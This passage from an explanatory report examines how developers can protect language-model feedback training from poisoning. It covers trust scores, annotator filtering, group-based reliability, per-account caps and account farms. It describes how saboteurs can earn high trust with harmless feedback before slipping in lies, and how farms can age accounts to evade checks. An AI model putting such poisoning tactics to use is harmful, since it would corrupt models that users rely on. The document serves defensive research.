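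The calculation also helps a developer choose settings, such as how fast the model learns, that balance ordinary accuracy against the worst case. In tests on image classification with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of attack each did less damage than the calculated limit. The team also applied the method to HelpSteer, a dataset of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness, but the reward model in that test was a weighted sum of features from an older language model. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks, including the models that companies train, to future work.

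The guarantee also depends on how accurately ε is estimated, and ε is a share of the data rather than of the users. If attackers control 1% of the accounts but each of those accounts sends ten times as much feedback as any other, they supply about 9% of the data.

### Honest users who disagree

The main objection to trust scores is that honest people also disagree with the consensus. The calculation at the start of this section depends on honest users rarely contradicting the model. But a pharmacist may keep correcting common mistakes about drugs, and someone may mark a phrase as harmless because it is friendly in their dialect, though it is an insult in most others. Their disagreements come from the same knowledge or background each time, so the longer their record, the more they look like saboteurs.

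Suppose the soft score gives equal weight to a user's average and the model's rating of the new message, and the system removes messages that score below 0.5. If the pharmacist's messages average 0.3 and the model rates her latest correction at 0.2, the correction scores 0.25 and is removed. A saboteur who has earned an average of 0.9 with harmless feedback can submit a lie that the model also rates at 0.2, and it will pass with 0.55.

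Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of conversations. The other is a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. They tested three common ways of ranking people by how their labels compare with everyone else's, then removed the lowest-ranked people.

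On the safety ratings, two of the methods classified people slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at 2% to 4%. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. As the methods removed more people, they often removed honest people who disagreed, and the average label moved away from the real non-spammers' average. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, even though 15% and 19% of the people in these datasets were spammers.

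Most of the spammers gave labels that looked like anyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with the consensus more often than a thoughtful person. SafetyMix's safe trolls behave like this, and the soft score caught only 6% of their bad examples.

Judging annotators by their own consistency avoids comparing them with the majority, but it also changes the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of how harmful prompts were. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the rest. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to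 screen annotators in advance. It is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### Protecting minorities without protecting campaigns

One response is to compare people with their own group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators and measures each person's reliability against their group's label. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the method recovered most of the minority's views even when the groups often disagreed. Its estimates of individual reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the methods Fleisig's team tested. It was less accurate for the minority than the majority because some items had too few minority annotators for it to distinguish disagreement from spam.

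To use this, a developer has to know which group each person belongs to. Asking chat users for their ethnicity or politics to interpret their complaints would be intrusive, and many would refuse or lie. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a developer could infer groups from behaviour instead. But then an organised campaign could become its own group, since its members agree with each other and differ from everyone else. The developer couldn't tell from labels alone whether those members had agreed to lie or sincerely held an unusual view.

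Another reply is to separate facts from tastes. If a developer checks a user's claims and finds that most are false, that is a good reason to give less weight to the user's other factual corrections, but not to doubt that the user really wants shorter answers. Under this rule, the developer would trust a user less only after failed checks, never because the user's tastes are rare. The pharmacist would gain trust if her corrections passed checks, ideally only on medical subjects and not on unrelated ones such as tax law. The rule does little about claims that nobody can check. Checking also costs money, so a developer could start with claims that would change many answers.

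The safest response is to cap each account's influence rather than exclude anyone. If each account could contribute at most five examples on a subject, a saboteur would need 20 accounts to plant the 100 examples that shifted the model's answers in Hillel's financial-news test. The pharmacist could still contribute five corrections, and the developer wouldn't have to decide who is honest. Suppose honest accounts supply two or three examples each, and an attacker with 1% of the accounts fills the cap on one subject. The attacker then supplies about 2% of all the data, but a far larger share of the feedback on that subject if few other people discuss it. A cap also spreads a training set over more users, which helped Peng's reward model. However, it reduces the influence of the most knowledgeable users as well as the most dishonest ones.

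### New accounts and account farms

Trust scores and caps both treat each account as one person. New users have no record, so a developer has to decide how much to trust them. A cautious developer could start every user with ten imaginary messages, five good and five bad. A user's score would then be 8/13, or 0.62, after three good messages and 5/13, or 0.38, after three bad ones. This avoids Huang's problem of extreme scores based on very few labels, but scores would barely differ in a log like WildChat, which has only two or three usable pieces of feedback per address.

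A low starting weight for new accounts hurts honest newcomers, while trusting new accounts generously encourages saboteurs to abandon an account once its score drops and open another. Account farms, which open or buy accounts in bulk, can get around a low starting weight by sending ordinary feedback for a few months first.

A developer can make it harder for one person to sway feedback with many accounts by requiring a phone number or a payment, or by counting feedback only from accounts above a certain age. It can also look for accounts that share a device or send similar messages within minutes of each other, though this will sometimes flag a school class working on the same assignment. Requiring a phone number or a payment also excludes people who can't pay or who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an abusive partner.

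All of these methods require the provider to link a person's messages over time. To limit the intrusion, a provider could store a running score and a count for each topic and delete the messages themselves. But a list of topics can still reveal a lot about someone, and if the provider wrongly discounted a user's feedback, the user would have no record to use in challenging the score.

Trust scores can also reinforce themselves. If a model learns mainly from trusted users, its predictions move closer to their views, and the next round of scoring gives those users even more trust. Ju and colleagues ask whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated rounds, but they didn't test this. A developer could guard against the problem by scoring users with a fixed model, or by having people regularly review a random sample of discounted feedback.
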